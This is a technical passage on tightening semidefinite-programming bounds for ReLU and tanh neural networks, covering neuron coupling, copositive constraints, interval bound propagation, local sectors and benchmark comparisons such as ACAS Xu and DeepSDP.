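For the two identical ReLU neurons on $[-1,1]$, the best bound provable from constraints on each neuron separately was $y_1-y_2 \le \frac12$. The pre-activations are equal, so the pairwise constraint reduces to $-(y_1-y_2)^2 \ge 0$. As in the earlier example with $-x^2 \ge 0$, the multiplier $\lambda = 1/(4d)$ certifies $y_1-y_2 \le d$ for every $d > 0$, but no multiplier certifies $y_1-y_2 \le 0$.

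The coupling also helps when the inputs differ by a constant. Take $g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-b)$ with $b > 0$, and write $t = y_1-y_2$. The pairwise constraint is $t(b-t) \ge 0$, and

$$(t-b)+\frac1b\,t(b-t) = -\frac{(t-b)^2}{b} \le 0$$

proves $g(x) \le b$ for all real $x$. This bound is exact, because $g$ equals $b$ whenever $x \ge b$.

### Repeated nonlinearities in control theory

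Control theorists had studied such constraints long before they were used for feedforward networks. In 1968 Willems and Brockett derived stability conditions from rearrangement inequalities. If $\phi$ is nondecreasing, the outputs $y_i$ are in the same order as the inputs $x_i$, so the sum $\sum_i y_i x_i$ cannot increase when the inputs are permuted. If the slope of $\phi$ is also at most 1, then $x_i - y_i$ never decreases as $x_i$ grows, and the same argument gives

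$$\sum_i y_i\big[(x_i-y_i)-(x_{\sigma(i)}-y_{\sigma(i)})\big] \ge 0$$

for every permutation $\sigma$. When $\sigma$ swaps two neurons and leaves the others in place, this is the pairwise constraint for slopes in $[0,1]$.

We can add these inequalities with nonnegative weights and, if $\phi(0) = 0$, include the sector constraints of the individual neurons. The result is

$$y^\top Q\,(x-y) \ge 0$$

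for every matrix $Q$ whose off-diagonal entries are at most zero and whose rows and columns all have nonnegative sums. Such matrices are called doubly hyperdominant. They are a static form of the Zames–Falb multipliers.

If $\phi$ is odd, like $\tanh$, then $(-x_j,-y_j)$ is another point on its graph. The slope restriction between this point and $(x_i,y_i)$ gives

$$(y_i+y_j)\,(x_i+x_j-y_i-y_j) \ge 0 .$$

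The off-diagonal entries of $Q$ may now have either sign, provided that $Q$ is diagonally dominant, meaning that each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, and likewise in its column. Chu and Glover used diagonally dominant matrices in 1999 to bound the gain of systems with repeated nonlinearities. D'Amato, Rotea, Megretski and Jönsson treated repeated nonlinearities with IQCs in 2001, and Kulkarni and Safonov characterized the multipliers for repeated monotone nonlinearities in 2002.

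### Products for the ReLU

The ReLU satisfies more than its slope restriction. Its output $y$ and the difference $y-x$ are both nonnegative, so for two neurons we can multiply a nonnegative quantity of one by a nonnegative quantity of the other:

$$y_1y_2 \ge 0,\qquad y_1(y_2-x_2) \ge 0,\qquad y_2(y_1-x_1) \ge 0,\qquad (y_1-x_1)(y_2-x_2) \ge 0 .$$

The pairwise slope constraint follows from these products and the equations $y_i(x_i-y_i) = 0$ because

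$$(y_1-y_2)(x_1-x_2-y_1+y_2) = y_1(x_1-y_1)+y_2(x_2-y_2)+y_1(y_2-x_2)+y_2(y_1-x_1).$$

For the identical neurons, where $x_1 = x_2 = x$, the products $y_1(y_2-x) \ge 0$ and $y_2(y_1-x) \ge 0$ therefore give $-(y_1-y_2)^2 \ge 0$ again. Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove more generally that constraints from doubly hyperdominant matrices $Q$ add nothing once the equations and the products are included. For the ReLU, the constraint $y^\top Q(x-y) \ge 0$ holds whenever the off-diagonal entries of $Q$ are nonpositive. The row and column sums don't matter, because the diagonal terms $y_i(x_i-y_i)$ are zero.

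The products can also prove bounds that the slope constraint cannot. For example, applying the ReLU twice to $x$ in $[-1,1]$ gives $y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(y_1)$. The second ReLU changes nothing, so $y_2-y_1$ is always zero. Since $x_2 = y_1$, the equation $y_2(y_1-y_2) = 0$ and the product $y_1(y_2-y_1) \ge 0$ add up to $-(y_2-y_1)^2 \ge 0$, which proves every positive bound on $y_2-y_1$, as before.

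Without the products, the best provable bound is at least 0.103. To see this, let $x$ be 1 or $-1$ with equal probability and let $y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. Set $y_2 \approx 0.854$ when $x = 1$ and $y_2 \approx 0.354$ when $x = -1$ (exactly, $\frac12+\frac{\sqrt2}{4}$ and $\frac{\sqrt2}{4}$). The constraints on each neuron and the slope constraint between the two neurons then hold on average, but $y_2-y_1$ averages about 0.104. The product $y_1(y_2-y_1)$ has a negative average, so including it rules out this distribution.

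Richardson, Turner and Gunn (2023) used properties specific to the ReLU to strengthen the circle and Popov criteria for feedback loops that contain ReLU networks. *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) adds another property, positive homogeneity: if $(x_i,y_i)$ lies on the ReLU's graph, so does $(c_ix_i,c_iy_i)$ for any $c_i \ge 0$. One can therefore apply the slope restriction to scaled points. After expanding the result and dropping the terms that the equations set to zero, only

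$$c_1c_2\big[y_1(y_2-x_2)+y_2(y_1-x_1)\big] \ge 0$$

remains, so scaled slope constraints add nothing if the products are already present.

### All valid constraints for a layer of ReLUs

Vahedi Noori and colleagues look for every quadratic form in the stacked vectors $x$ and $y$ that is nonnegative whenever $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. A set of constraints is complete if it contains all of them. For $n$ neurons, they divide the inputs by sign. Let $D$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a $-1$ for each inactive one. Every input with these signs has the form $x = D\bar x$ with $\bar x \ge 0$ in each entry, and its output is $y = \frac12(I+D)\bar x$. Substituting both into the form with matrix $M$ leaves

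$$\bar x^\top M_D\,\bar x, \qquad M_D = \begin{bmatrix} D\\ \frac12(I+D)\end{bmatrix}^{\!\top} M\begin{bmatrix} D\\ \frac12(I+D)\end{bmatrix}.$$

This has to be nonnegative for all $\bar x$ with nonnegative entries. A symmetric matrix with that property is called copositive, so $M$ belongs to the complete set exactly when $M_D$ is copositive for each of the $2^n$ sign patterns.

Copositivity is weaker than positive semidefiniteness. For example, $\begin{bmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{bmatrix}$ is copositive, since $2\bar x_1\bar x_2$ is nonnegative when both entries are, but it has the eigenvalue $-1$. Copositivity arises here because each sign pattern covers only one orthant of the input space. The Householder activation has two branches, each covering a half-space. A quadratic form takes the same value at $z$ and $-z$, so one that is nonnegative on a half-space is nonnegative everywhere. Vahedi Noori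 and colleagues therefore need only two ordinary semidefinite conditions for this activation.

Testing whether a matrix is copositive is coNP-complete, so the usual approach is to require the matrix to be the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix with nonnegative entries. Every such sum is copositive. Every copositive matrix with up to four rows can be written this way, but some with five or more rows cannot, so for larger matrices this requirement excludes some valid constraints.

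There is also a description with a single copositive matrix. Let $p = y-x$ and $q = y$, which are both nonnegative, and consider the forms

$$\begin{bmatrix} p\\ q\end{bmatrix}^{\!\top} R\begin{bmatrix} p\\ q\end{bmatrix}+\sum_i\mu_i\,p_iq_i, \qquad R \text{ copositive},\quad \mu_i \text{ of either sign}.$$

They are valid because $p_iq_i = 0$ for a ReLU, and they include every valid form. Given any valid form, we can use the equations $p_iq_i = 0$ to change the coefficient of each $p_iq_i$ to the sum of the coefficients of $p_i^2$ and $q_i^2$. Increasing $p_i$ and decreasing $q_i$ by the same amount then changes the form's value linearly. From any point with nonnegative entries, we can therefore move in this direction or the opposite one, without increasing the value, until $p_i$ or $q_i$ is zero. Doing this for each neuron in turn leads to a point on the ReLU's graph, where the form is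 nonnegative. The modified form was therefore nonnegative at the starting point too, so it is copositive.

Vahedi Noori and colleagues analyze a feedback loop with four ReLUs whose influence on the loop they scale by a factor $a$. With a single relaxed copositive matrix, they cannot prove stability for $a \ge 0.699$. With the 16 sign-pattern conditions, they prove it up to about 1.10. The difference must come from the relaxation, because the two descriptions are equivalent under exact copositivity. The relaxation is exact for the 4×4 matrices in the 16 conditions, but not in general for the 8×8 single matrix. Vahedi Noori and colleagues instead take the difference as a sign that the constraints built from a single matrix are incomplete. Testing 20 values of $a$ took 22.1 seconds with the 16 conditions and 17.5 with the single matrix, but the number of sign-pattern conditions doubles with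 each added neuron.

With a single matrix, the positive semidefinite part of the relaxation never helps, because it only adds a sum of squares to an expression that must be at or below zero for the certificate to hold. Removing it leaves a nonnegative multiplier for each product of two nonnegative quantities. For $n$ neurons there are $2n(n-1)$ products between different neurons, in addition to the $n$ equations. For two neurons the copositive matrix has only four rows, so the four products and two equations are enough to prove everything that can be proved with quadratic forms in the neurons' inputs and outputs.

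### Doubly nonnegative relaxations

Products can also involve the input set. The single ReLU on $[-5,1]$ has a maximum of 1, but the product of the two input limits gave only the bound $\frac98$. If we multiply the slack $1-x$ of the upper limit by the output $y$ instead, we get

$$(y-1)+y(1-x)+y(x-y) = -(1-y)^2 \le 0,$$

which proves $y \le 1$. The certificate does not use the lower limit, so the bound remains exact however far the interval extends to the left.

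A systematic version requires the product of every two nonnegative quantities to be nonnegative. These quantities can be outputs $y_i$, differences $y_i-x_i$ or slacks of the input set. In Shor's relaxation, the matrix $Z$ holds the average product of each pair of quantities. If we choose the nonnegative quantities as coordinates, the added constraints require every entry of $Z$ to be nonnegative. A positive semidefinite matrix with no negative entries is called doubly nonnegative.

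The relaxation would be exact if $Z$ were required to be completely positive, meaning that it is a sum of matrices $vv^\top$ with entrywise nonnegative vectors $v$. Brown and colleagues proved this for ReLU networks, but even testing whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard. The doubly nonnegative relaxation keeps only the two tractable requirements, that $Z$ is positive semidefinite and has nonnegative entries. Its dual is the certificate with a multiplier for each product.

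In *(DNN)^2*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) tested this relaxation on randomly generated ReLU networks with two inputs and compared it with mixed-integer programming, which finds the true optimum. They varied the width of networks with one hidden layer and the depth of networks with four neurons per layer, using 100 networks for each shape. The relaxation was exact in all but two instances. An ordinary semidefinite relaxation without the entrywise constraints became looser as the networks grew. The results are encouraging, but all the networks were small and had random weights, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the relaxation is exact as often for larger, trained networks.

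The relaxation takes a lot of computation to solve because $Z$ has more than two rows per neuron and nearly every entry has its own constraint. On a network with 11 layers of 11 neurons, a standard interior-point solver ran out of memory. Zhang and colleagues avoid storing $Z$ by writing it as $YY^\top$, where $Y$ has only two columns. This makes the problem much smaller but no longer convex. A local optimum of the smaller problem can lie on the wrong side of the relaxation's true value, and then it does not bound the network's output.

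Zhang and colleagues therefore look for multipliers that confirm the result. When many entries of $Z$ are zero at once, the multipliers are not unique, and the ones the solver returns may fail even though others would succeed. They search all candidates for the multipliers that maximize the smallest eigenvalue of the certificate's matrix, which must be nonnegative in their sign convention. Between 84% and 100% of the solutions were global optima of the relaxation, depending on the shape of the network. In their timing test, the factored problem scaled much better than the direct one. But the search for multipliers is itself a semidefinite program with a matrix as large as $Z$, so the speed-up does not carry over to certified bounds until that search scales as well.

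### Why differences cannot be coupled

The invalid version of LipSDP applied the matrix $T$ to the changes $\Delta x_i$ and $\Delta y_i$ in each neuron's pre-activation and output between two runs of the network. For slopes in $[0,1]$, this amounts to assuming that

$$(\Delta y_i-\Delta y_j)\,(\Delta x_i-\Delta x_j-\Delta y_i+\Delta y_j) \ge 0 .$$

This inequality is false. Suppose the pre-activation of one ReLU moves from 0 to 1 and that of another from $-1$ to 0. Both inputs change by 1, but the first output changes by 1 and the second does not change. The left side equals $1\cdot(0-1) = -1$.

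The slope restriction compares two points on the graph, whereas this inequality involves four. The change in a neuron's output depends on where its input starts, so the map from $\Delta x_i$ to $\Delta y_i$ can differ between neurons even when they share an activation function.

The error can produce a false certificate. Consider $g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-b)$ again, with $b > 0$. Both pre-activations change by the same amount, so the false inequality becomes $-(\Delta y_1-\Delta y_2)^2 \ge 0$. Adding it to the property with a multiplier of 1 gives

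$$(\Delta y_1-\Delta y_2)^2-\rho\,\Delta x^2-(\Delta y_1-\Delta y_2)^2 = -\rho\,\Delta x^2 ,$$

which is never positive even for $\rho = 0$. The program would certify a Lipschitz constant of zero, although the true constant is 1. With a diagonal $T$ the error cannot arise, because each neuron's changes appear only in its own slope constraint. DeepSDP is not affected, because it couples the values of neurons within a single run.

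Some inequalities do link the changes of different neurons correctly. Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove that

$$(\Delta x_i-\Delta x_j)^2+2\,\Delta y_i\,\Delta y_j \ge 0 .$$

If $\Delta x_i$ and $\Delta x_j$ have the same sign, so do the output changes, and both terms are nonnegative. If the signs differ, then $\Delta y_i\Delta y_j \ge \Delta x_i\Delta x_j$, and the left side is at least $\Delta x_i^2+\Delta x_j^2$. The inequality follows from the slope restriction of each neuron alone, so it excludes no points that the separate constraints allow.

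For ReLUs, the slope restriction is already exact for each neuron, and the neurons' starting points can be chosen independently, so no valid constraint on the changes alone can exclude any combination of changes that these restrictions allow. Linking the neurons can therefore reduce only the loss from the S-procedure, which can be noticeable. For a network with three ReLUs, Vahedi Noori and colleagues obtain a Lipschitz bound of 1.2528 from separate slope constraints. Adding the inequality above does not improve it. A relaxation of the complete set of incremental constraints, with 64 copositivity conditions, lowers the bound to 1.1817. The largest ratio of output change to input change they found among ten million random pairs of inputs matches this bound to four decimals, so the bound is essentially exact.

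### Which neurons to couple

Coupling every pair of neurons soon requires too much computation. For 300 ReLUs, the products between neurons alone need 179,400 multipliers. Fazlyab and colleagues report that most pairwise couplings did not tighten their bounds, and they leave open how to tell in advance which ones will.

In experiments on random ReLU networks with two inputs, two outputs and ten neurons per layer, coupling neurons tightened the six-facet polytopes enclosing the outputs, especially for deeper networks. Removing the couplings within a layer did not reduce precision in these tests, whereas couplings between layers were very effective.

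This is not a general rule, because the two identical neurons are in the same layer and coupling them lowers their bound from $\frac12$ to practically zero. Neurons with random incoming weights are seldom so similar, but a trained network may well contain near-duplicates, and then couplings within a layer could matter.

Khalife and colleagues limit the computation by dividing the neurons into blocks and coupling only those in the same block. Each block gets the equations and a relaxed copositive matrix. With at most ten neurons per block, 300 neurons need no more than 5,400 products. The complete set, with one condition per sign pattern, would require 1,024 semidefinite conditions for each block of ten. Blocks can contain consecutive neurons, even across a layer boundary, or, to target near-duplicates, neurons of one layer whose incoming weight vectors point in similar directions.

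Khalife and colleagues applied the method to the ACAS Xu networks, a standard benchmark of collision-avoidance controllers for aircraft. For one input set, the coupling narrowed the average ranges of the five outputs by 28% to 30% compared with the exact description of each separate ReLU. The average solver time rose from 8.3 to 239 seconds per bound. Part of this increase may be avoidable, because they include the positive semidefinite part of each block's matrix, which cannot improve a bound. Dropping it would remove one semidefinite condition per block.

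## Tightening the constraints with bounds on each neuron's input

Coupling neurons can add thousands of multipliers. We can tighten the constraints with far less computation by finding an interval $[l,u]$ that contains each neuron's pre-activation for every input in the given set, then describing the activation function only on that interval. In all their experiments, Fazlyab and colleagues used interval bound propagation (IBP) to compute these intervals before solving DeepSDP.

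### Interval bound propagation

Suppose the values of one layer lie in a box with centre $c$ and half-widths $r$. A pre-activation $w^\top x+b$ is largest when every coordinate with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every coordinate with a negative weight is at its lower limit. The pre-activation therefore ranges over

$$w^\top c+b\;\pm\;\sum_j|w_j|\,r_j .$$

For a whole layer, the new centre is $Wc+b$ and the new half-widths are $|W|r$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Common activation functions never decrease, so applying them to the end points of each neuron's interval gives the box for the next layer.

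Take a ReLU network with inputs $x_1,x_2$ in $[-1,1]$, three neurons in the first layer and one in the second. Neuron $i$ has pre-activation $v_i$ and output $y_i$.

| Pre-activation | IBP interval | True range |
|---|---|---|
| $v_1 = x_1+x_2+1$ | $[-1,3]$ | $[-1,3]$ |
| $v_2 = x_1+x_2+2$ | $[0,4]$ | $[0,4]$ |
| $v_3 = x_1-x_2-2$ | $[-4,0]$ | $[-4,0]$ |
| $v_4 = y_2-y_1+y_3$ | $[-3,4]$ | $[0,1]$ |

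The first three intervals are exact because IBP computes the true range of each output of a single affine map on a box. For the last neuron, IBP starts from $y_1\in[0,3]$, $y_2\in[0,4]$ and $y_3=0$. The centre is $2-1.5=0.5$ and the half-width is $2+1.5=3.5$, so the interval is $[-3,4]$, which is seven times as long as the true range.

### Neurons with a known mode

The intervals show that neuron 2 is always active, so $y_2=v_2$, and that neuron 3 is always inactive, so $y_3=0$. Neither neuron needs a quadratic constraint. Khalife and colleagues delete an inactive neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, and replace an active neuron's ReLU with the identity. If we also substitute the active neuron's affine formula into the next layer, the DeepSDP matrix for this example shrinks from seven rows to five. In deep networks, this substitution also links layers that were not adjacent,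 which fills in some of the zero blocks that sparse solvers exploit.

Fazlyab and colleagues keep such neurons in the matrix and narrow their constraints. An active ReLU gets the sector $[1,1]$ and an inactive one $[0,0]$, and the equations $y=x$ and $y=0$ have multipliers of either sign. For two neurons that are both active or both inactive, the pairwise slope constraint also becomes an equation. With $x_i$ as the pre-activation of neuron $i$ and $[\alpha_i,\beta_i]$ as its sector, the weighted sum is

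$$\sum_i\big[\lambda_i(y_i-\alpha_ix_i)(\beta_ix_i-y_i)+\nu_i(y_i-x_i)+\eta_iy_i\big]+\sum_{i<j}\lambda_{ij}(y_i-y_j)(x_i-x_j-y_i+y_j)\ge0 .$$

The terms that are quadratic in the outputs add up to $-y^\top(\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)+T)\,y$, where $T$ is the coupling matrix from the previous section. Fazlyab and colleagues' local version of the matrix has only $T$ in this block, but their derivation and global version include $\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)$, so the omission looks like a misprint. Copying it into code is dangerous because the sector term for a ReLU with unknown mode would become $\lambda_ix_iy_i$. Since $\lambda_i$ may be negative, the solver could then assume $-x_iy_i\ge0$, which is false for every positive $x_i$.

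### Intervals for an uncertain ReLU

When $l<0<u$, the interval still provides two more constraints, one on the neuron's input and one on its output:

$$(x-l)(u-x)\ge0,\qquad y(u-y)\ge0 .$$

For the single ReLU on $[-5,1]$, the input constraint alone gave the bound $\frac98$. The output constraint restores the exact value 1, although IBP had already found that value. More usefully, the two constraints together recover the upper edge of the triangle relaxation:

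$$y-\frac{x+5}{6}+\frac{(x+5)(1-x)}{36}+\frac{y(x-y)}{3}+\frac{2y(1-y)}{3}=-\left(y-\frac{x+5}{6}\right)^2\le0 .$$

A similar identity exists whenever $-l\ge u$. If $u>-l$, we can replace the output constraint by $(y-x)(-l-y+x)\ge0$, which holds because $y-x$ lies between 0 and $-l$. With these constraints, DeepSDP can reproduce any proof that a linear program finds from the triangle relaxation with the same intervals.

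### Local sectors for tanh

A local sector is a sector bound that holds only on a stated interval. To find one for $\tanh$, we need the smallest and largest values of $\tanh(x)/x$. This ratio is the same at $x$ and $-x$, approaches 1 at zero, and falls as $|x|$ grows. Let $M$ be the largest and $m$ the smallest value of $|x|$ on $[l,u]$. Then, for intervals of either sign,

$$\alpha=\frac{\tanh M}{M},\qquad \beta=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } m=0,\\[2pt] \dfrac{\tanh m}{m} & \text{if } m>0.\end{cases}$$

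The sector of $\tanh$ is $[0.762,1]$ on $[-1,1]$, $[0.482,1]$ on $[-2,2]$ and about $[0.200,1]$ on $[-5,5]$. The sigmoid equals $\frac12+\frac12\tanh(x/2)$, so its sector around $(0,\frac12)$ follows from that of $\tanh$. On $[-2,2]$ it is $[0.190,0.25]$, compared with $[0,0.25]$ without input bounds.

For intervals that don't contain zero, Fazlyab and colleagues set $\alpha=\tanh(u)/u$ and $\beta=\tanh(l)/l$. This is right for positive intervals but swaps the two constants for negative ones. For example, it gives $\alpha=0.762$ and $\beta=0.482$ on $[-2,-1]$. The swap doesn't change the product in $(y-\alpha x)(\beta x-y)\ge0$, but it can cause errors in a program that uses the constants separately.

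A local sector raises the slope of the lower line but, if the interval contains zero, leaves the upper line at slope 1. On $[-1,1]$ the sector therefore still contains the point $(1,1)$, so the best provable upper bound on $\tanh(x)$ remains 1. Adding the output constraint $(y+0.762)(0.762-y)\ge0$ lowers the bound to the true maximum, about 0.762.

Sectors centred at the origin give loose bounds on intervals away from zero. On $[1,2]$, the local sector allows values from 0.723 to 1.142 at $x=1.5$, where $\tanh$ equals 0.905. Since $\tanh$ is concave for positive inputs, its graph on this interval lies above the chord joining the end points and below the tangent at the midpoint. The product of these two linear inequalities is a valid quadratic constraint. Together with the input constraint, it narrows the range at $x=1.5$ to $[0.863,0.905]$.

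Yin and colleagues need sectors centred at a neuron's equilibrium input $x_\star$. As $x$ moves across the interval, the slope of the chord from $x_\star$ to $x$ has a single peak, so it is smallest at one of the interval's ends:

$$\alpha=\min\left(\frac{\tanh u-\tanh x_\star}{u-x_\star},\;\frac{\tanh x_\star-\tanh l}{x_\star-l}\right).$$

They take $\beta=1$ and note that one can tighten it. For $x_\star=1$ on $[0,2]$, the largest chord slope is 0.762, so the sector is $[0.202,0.762]$. Over all inputs, the tightest sector around the same point is $[0,0.816]$. In a feedback loop, these intervals depend on the region to be certified, which complicates the search for a region of attraction.

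### Why the intervals widen with depth

In the example network, $y_1$ and $y_2$ both increase with $x_1+x_2$, so most of the change cancels in $v_4=y_2-y_1$. IBP does not account for this relationship. Its lower limit of $-3$ comes from combining $y_1=3$ with $y_2=0$, which no input can produce.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, quantify this effect for networks without activation functions. If every input interval has half-width $\epsilon$, the true half-widths after two layers are $\epsilon$ times the row sums of $|W^1W^0|$, but IBP uses the row sums of $|W^1||W^0|$. The two agree if and only if, for each input and output, the contributions through all the hidden neurons have the same sign. With random weights, a sum of $n$ contributions typically grows like $\sqrt n$, while the sum of their absolute values grows like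 $n$. Mao and colleagues prove that, in a newly initialized network, the ratio of the true interval width to the IBP interval width falls polynomially with the network's width and exponentially with its depth. In their example of a small ReLU classifier, the wrong class always scores at least 0.3 below the right one, but IBP only shows that it scores at most 0.6 above, so IBP cannot certify the classification.

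Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) report in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that IBP bounds can be quite weak for general networks, but that a network trained with a suitable loss adapts until the bounds are tight. Mao and colleagues find that such training reduces accuracy, and that training methods without IBP barely tighten the bounds. If a network was trained without verification in mind, its IBP intervals are likely to be loose in the deeper layers.

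### Intervals from relaxations and polytopes

A linear relaxation keeps track of some of the relationships that IBP drops. In the example, the triangle for neuron 1 gives $y_1\le\frac34(x_1+x_2+2)$, so

$$v_4=x_1+x_2+2-y_1\ge\tfrac14(x_1+x_2+2)\ge0 .$$

The inequality $y_1\ge v_1$ gives $v_4\le1$. The interval is now exact, and it shows that neuron 4 is always active. Only neuron 1 still needs quadratic constraints, and the matrix has four rows.

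Khalife and colleagues use the quadratic constraints to obtain tighter intervals. They enclose each hidden layer's outputs in a polytope with fixed facet directions, solving one semidefinite program per facet. These programs use the current intervals and the exact description of each ReLU. Khalife and colleagues then solve linear programs over the polytope to bound each pre-activation of the next layer. They intersect the results with the IBP intervals, remove any neurons whose mode is now known, and continue with the next layer.

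The facet directions determine how much information the polytope keeps. With only the coordinate directions it is a box, and the linear programs give no tighter bounds than interval arithmetic on that box. In the example, the direction $y_2-y_1$ would capture the cancellation. Khalife and colleagues suggest adding all directions $\pm y_i\pm y_j$, or the directions that the next weight matrix amplifies most (its leading right-singular vectors). One could also use the rows of the next weight matrix, so that each semidefinite program bounds a pre-activation directly. With the same constraints, these bounds can't be looser than those computed from the polytope.

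Because later programs rely on these bounds, each bound needs the same numerical checking as a final certificate.

### Quadratics fitted to a curve

For the ReLU, local intervals supplement a description that is already exact. For $\tanh$, Khalife and colleagues replace the sector by a family of quadratic inequalities that they fit to the curve on $[-20,20]$. (In their networks, IBP keeps all pre-activations within this range.) A candidate $q(x,y)$ has six coefficients, which they collect in a vector $a$. They choose it with three groups of sample points: points on one stretch of the curve that the candidate should follow closely, points along the whole curve, and points off the curve that it should exclude. The coefficients solve the convex program

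$$\min\;\frac{\rho}{2}\|a\|^2+\text{weighted sum of all } s_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \begin{cases} q(x_i,y_i)\ge\delta-s_i & \text{on the curve},\\ q(x_i,y_i)\le-\delta+s_i & \text{off the curve},\end{cases}\qquad s_i\ge0 ,$$

with a margin $\delta>0$ and a weight $\rho>0$ that keeps the coefficients small. The slacks $s_i$ let the program miss some sample points at a price.

The program guarantees nothing between the samples, so each candidate needs a proof. Khalife and colleagues cut $[-20,20]$ into ten pieces. On the eight inner pieces they approximate $\tanh$ by polynomials of degree seven, and on the two tails by constants. If $p$ is the approximation on a piece and $\varepsilon$ bounds its error, the graph lies in the strip $|y-p(x)|\le\varepsilon$. They then look for polynomials $\sigma_j$ such that

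$$q-\sum_j\sigma_j\,g_j \quad\text{and every } \sigma_j \text{ are sums of squares,}$$

where the inequalities $g_j\ge0$ describe the piece and its strip. A sum of squares is never negative, so $q\ge0$ on the strip and therefore on the curve. This is the S-procedure with polynomials in place of constant multipliers, and the search is again a semidefinite program.

The final family has eight fitted inequalities plus $1-y^2\ge0$. It gave the narrower output ranges for random $\tanh$ networks mentioned earlier, but it needs nine multipliers per neuron instead of two. Because the strip has some thickness, a fitted quadratic generally stays slightly positive on the curve. This is harmless when bounding outputs, but in a convergence proof these quadratics can't replace offset sectors, whose expressions are exactly zero at the equilibrium.

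### A suspension with a saturating actuator

The same construction works for functions outside neural networks. Khalife and colleagues fit four quadratics to the saturation function, which equals its input between $-1$ and 1 and is constant on either side of that interval, and again add $1-y^2\ge0$. Because saturation is piecewise linear, they can verify the quadratics on its exact graph without a strip.

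In *Computation of invariant sets for discrete-time uncertain systems*, Khalife, Abou Jaoude and colleagues test their method on a car's active suspension whose control force saturates at 100 newtons. They look for the smallest ellipsoid $x^\top Xx\le1$ that the state never leaves once inside, by minimizing $-\log\det X$. This objective is 30.95 with the fitted quadratics and 41.73 with a local sector. Since the volume is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det X}$, the sector's ellipsoid is about 220 times larger. These values include auxiliary states that describe an uncertain parameter. For the projection onto the remaining states, the objectives are 9.71 and 14.60, so the sector's ellipsoid is about 11.5 times larger.

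### Results on ACAS Xu

On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, Khalife and colleagues combined polytope propagation with coupling ReLUs in blocks. The table shows the average width of the range computed for the first of the five outputs, on the input set of one benchmark property. The existing tools NNV, CORA and $\alpha$-CROWN propagate star sets, zonotopes and optimized linear bounds, respectively.

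| Method | Average width | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ReLU constraints, IBP intervals | 182.2 | 8.3 s per bound |
| The same with coupling | 128.2 | 239 s per bound |
| The same with coupling and polytope propagation | 93.1 | 258 s per bound, plus propagation |
| NNV | 332.0 | 5.9 s per network |
| $\alpha$-CROWN | 373.3 | 3.1 s per network |
| CORA | 5,241.5 | 0.16 s per network |

The other four outputs show nearly the same ratios. With coupling already in place, the better intervals narrow the first output's range by another 27%. Khalife and colleagues don't report polytope propagation without coupling, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain without coupling, which is the slow part. The five outputs need ten bounds, which take about 43 minutes of solver time per network, not counting the propagation. A single facet takes 0.03 seconds in the first layer and 14.2 seconds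 in the sixth.

The intervals improve most in the deep layers, where IBP's are loosest. They are 39.3% narrower than IBP's in the fifth hidden layer and 61.9% narrower in the sixth. With more facet directions, the reduction in the sixth layer reaches 96–98%. Using the intervals in $\alpha$-CROWN, another verifier, narrows its output ranges by about 33%.

Khalife and colleagues also verified three of the benchmark's safety properties on all the networks to which they apply. Two of these require that the first output is not the smallest, so at least one difference $y_i-y_1$ with $i\ge2$ must be at most zero. Which difference this is may depend on the input, so a single program searches for weights $\mu_i\ge0$, not all zero, that make $\sum_i\mu_i(y_i-y_1)\le0$ provable. This is enough because the sum would be positive if every difference were positive. When no weights work, they split the input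 set and try again on each part. They can reuse the intervals from the full set, which remain valid on each part, instead of repeating the propagation.

### What good intervals leave loose

Even exact intervals describe each neuron separately. The two identical ReLUs on $[-1,1]$ already have exact intervals, but without constraints coupling the two neurons, the best provable bound on $y_1-y_2$ is $\frac12$. Adding the output constraints $y_i(1-y_i)\ge0$ does not improve this bound, because the random values that ruled out a better one also satisfy these constraints on average.

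The further constraints $(y_i-x)(1-y_i+x)\ge0$ exclude those values, but they can't close the gap. Let $x$ be 0 with probability $\frac34$ and $-1$ with probability $\frac14$, and set $y_1=\frac14+\frac x2$ and $y_2=0$. Then all the constraints on the individual neurons hold on average, and the mean of $y_1-y_2$ is $\frac18$, although the true difference is always zero.

Splitting the input interval at zero solves this example without coupling. On each half, both neurons have a known mode, and substitution makes their difference exactly zero. For a network with $n$ uncertain ReLUs, the same strategy may need up to $2^n$ parts. A $\tanh$ neuron never becomes exactly linear, but its local sector narrows quickly as the input interval shrinks. The gap between the sector's two lines is 0.238 at the edge of $[-1,1]$ and 0.038 at the edge of $[-\frac12,\frac12]$.

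## Measured tightness and cost against other verifiers

Every refinement so far uses more computation to gain precision, so its value depends on what other verifiers achieve in the same time. Few comparisons have been published, and most use small networks with random weights.

### DeepSDP's first comparison

Fazlyab and colleagues compared four ways of bounding the largest output of a ReLU network. Their networks had ten inputs, one output and one to five hidden layers, with 100 random networks for each depth. Each input could vary by up to 0.2 from 1. Mixed-integer programming gave the exact maximum when it finished. SDR is an earlier semidefinite relaxation for ReLU networks. The table gives average bounds, with average times in seconds in brackets. The linear program took negligible time.

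| Hidden layers | Exact maximum | DeepSDP | SDR | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 (0.04) | 1.12 (0.82) | 1.13 (0.55) | 1.81 |
| 2 | 2.04 (26.0) | 2.52 (8.26) | 2.74 (4.71) | 7.62 |
| 3 | – | 11.08 (34.2) | 12.21 (31.2) | 50.60 |
| 4 | – | 47.74 (79.0) | 54.15 (94.7) | 368.65 |
| 5 | – | 218.8 (165) | 266.3 (208) | 3004.9 |

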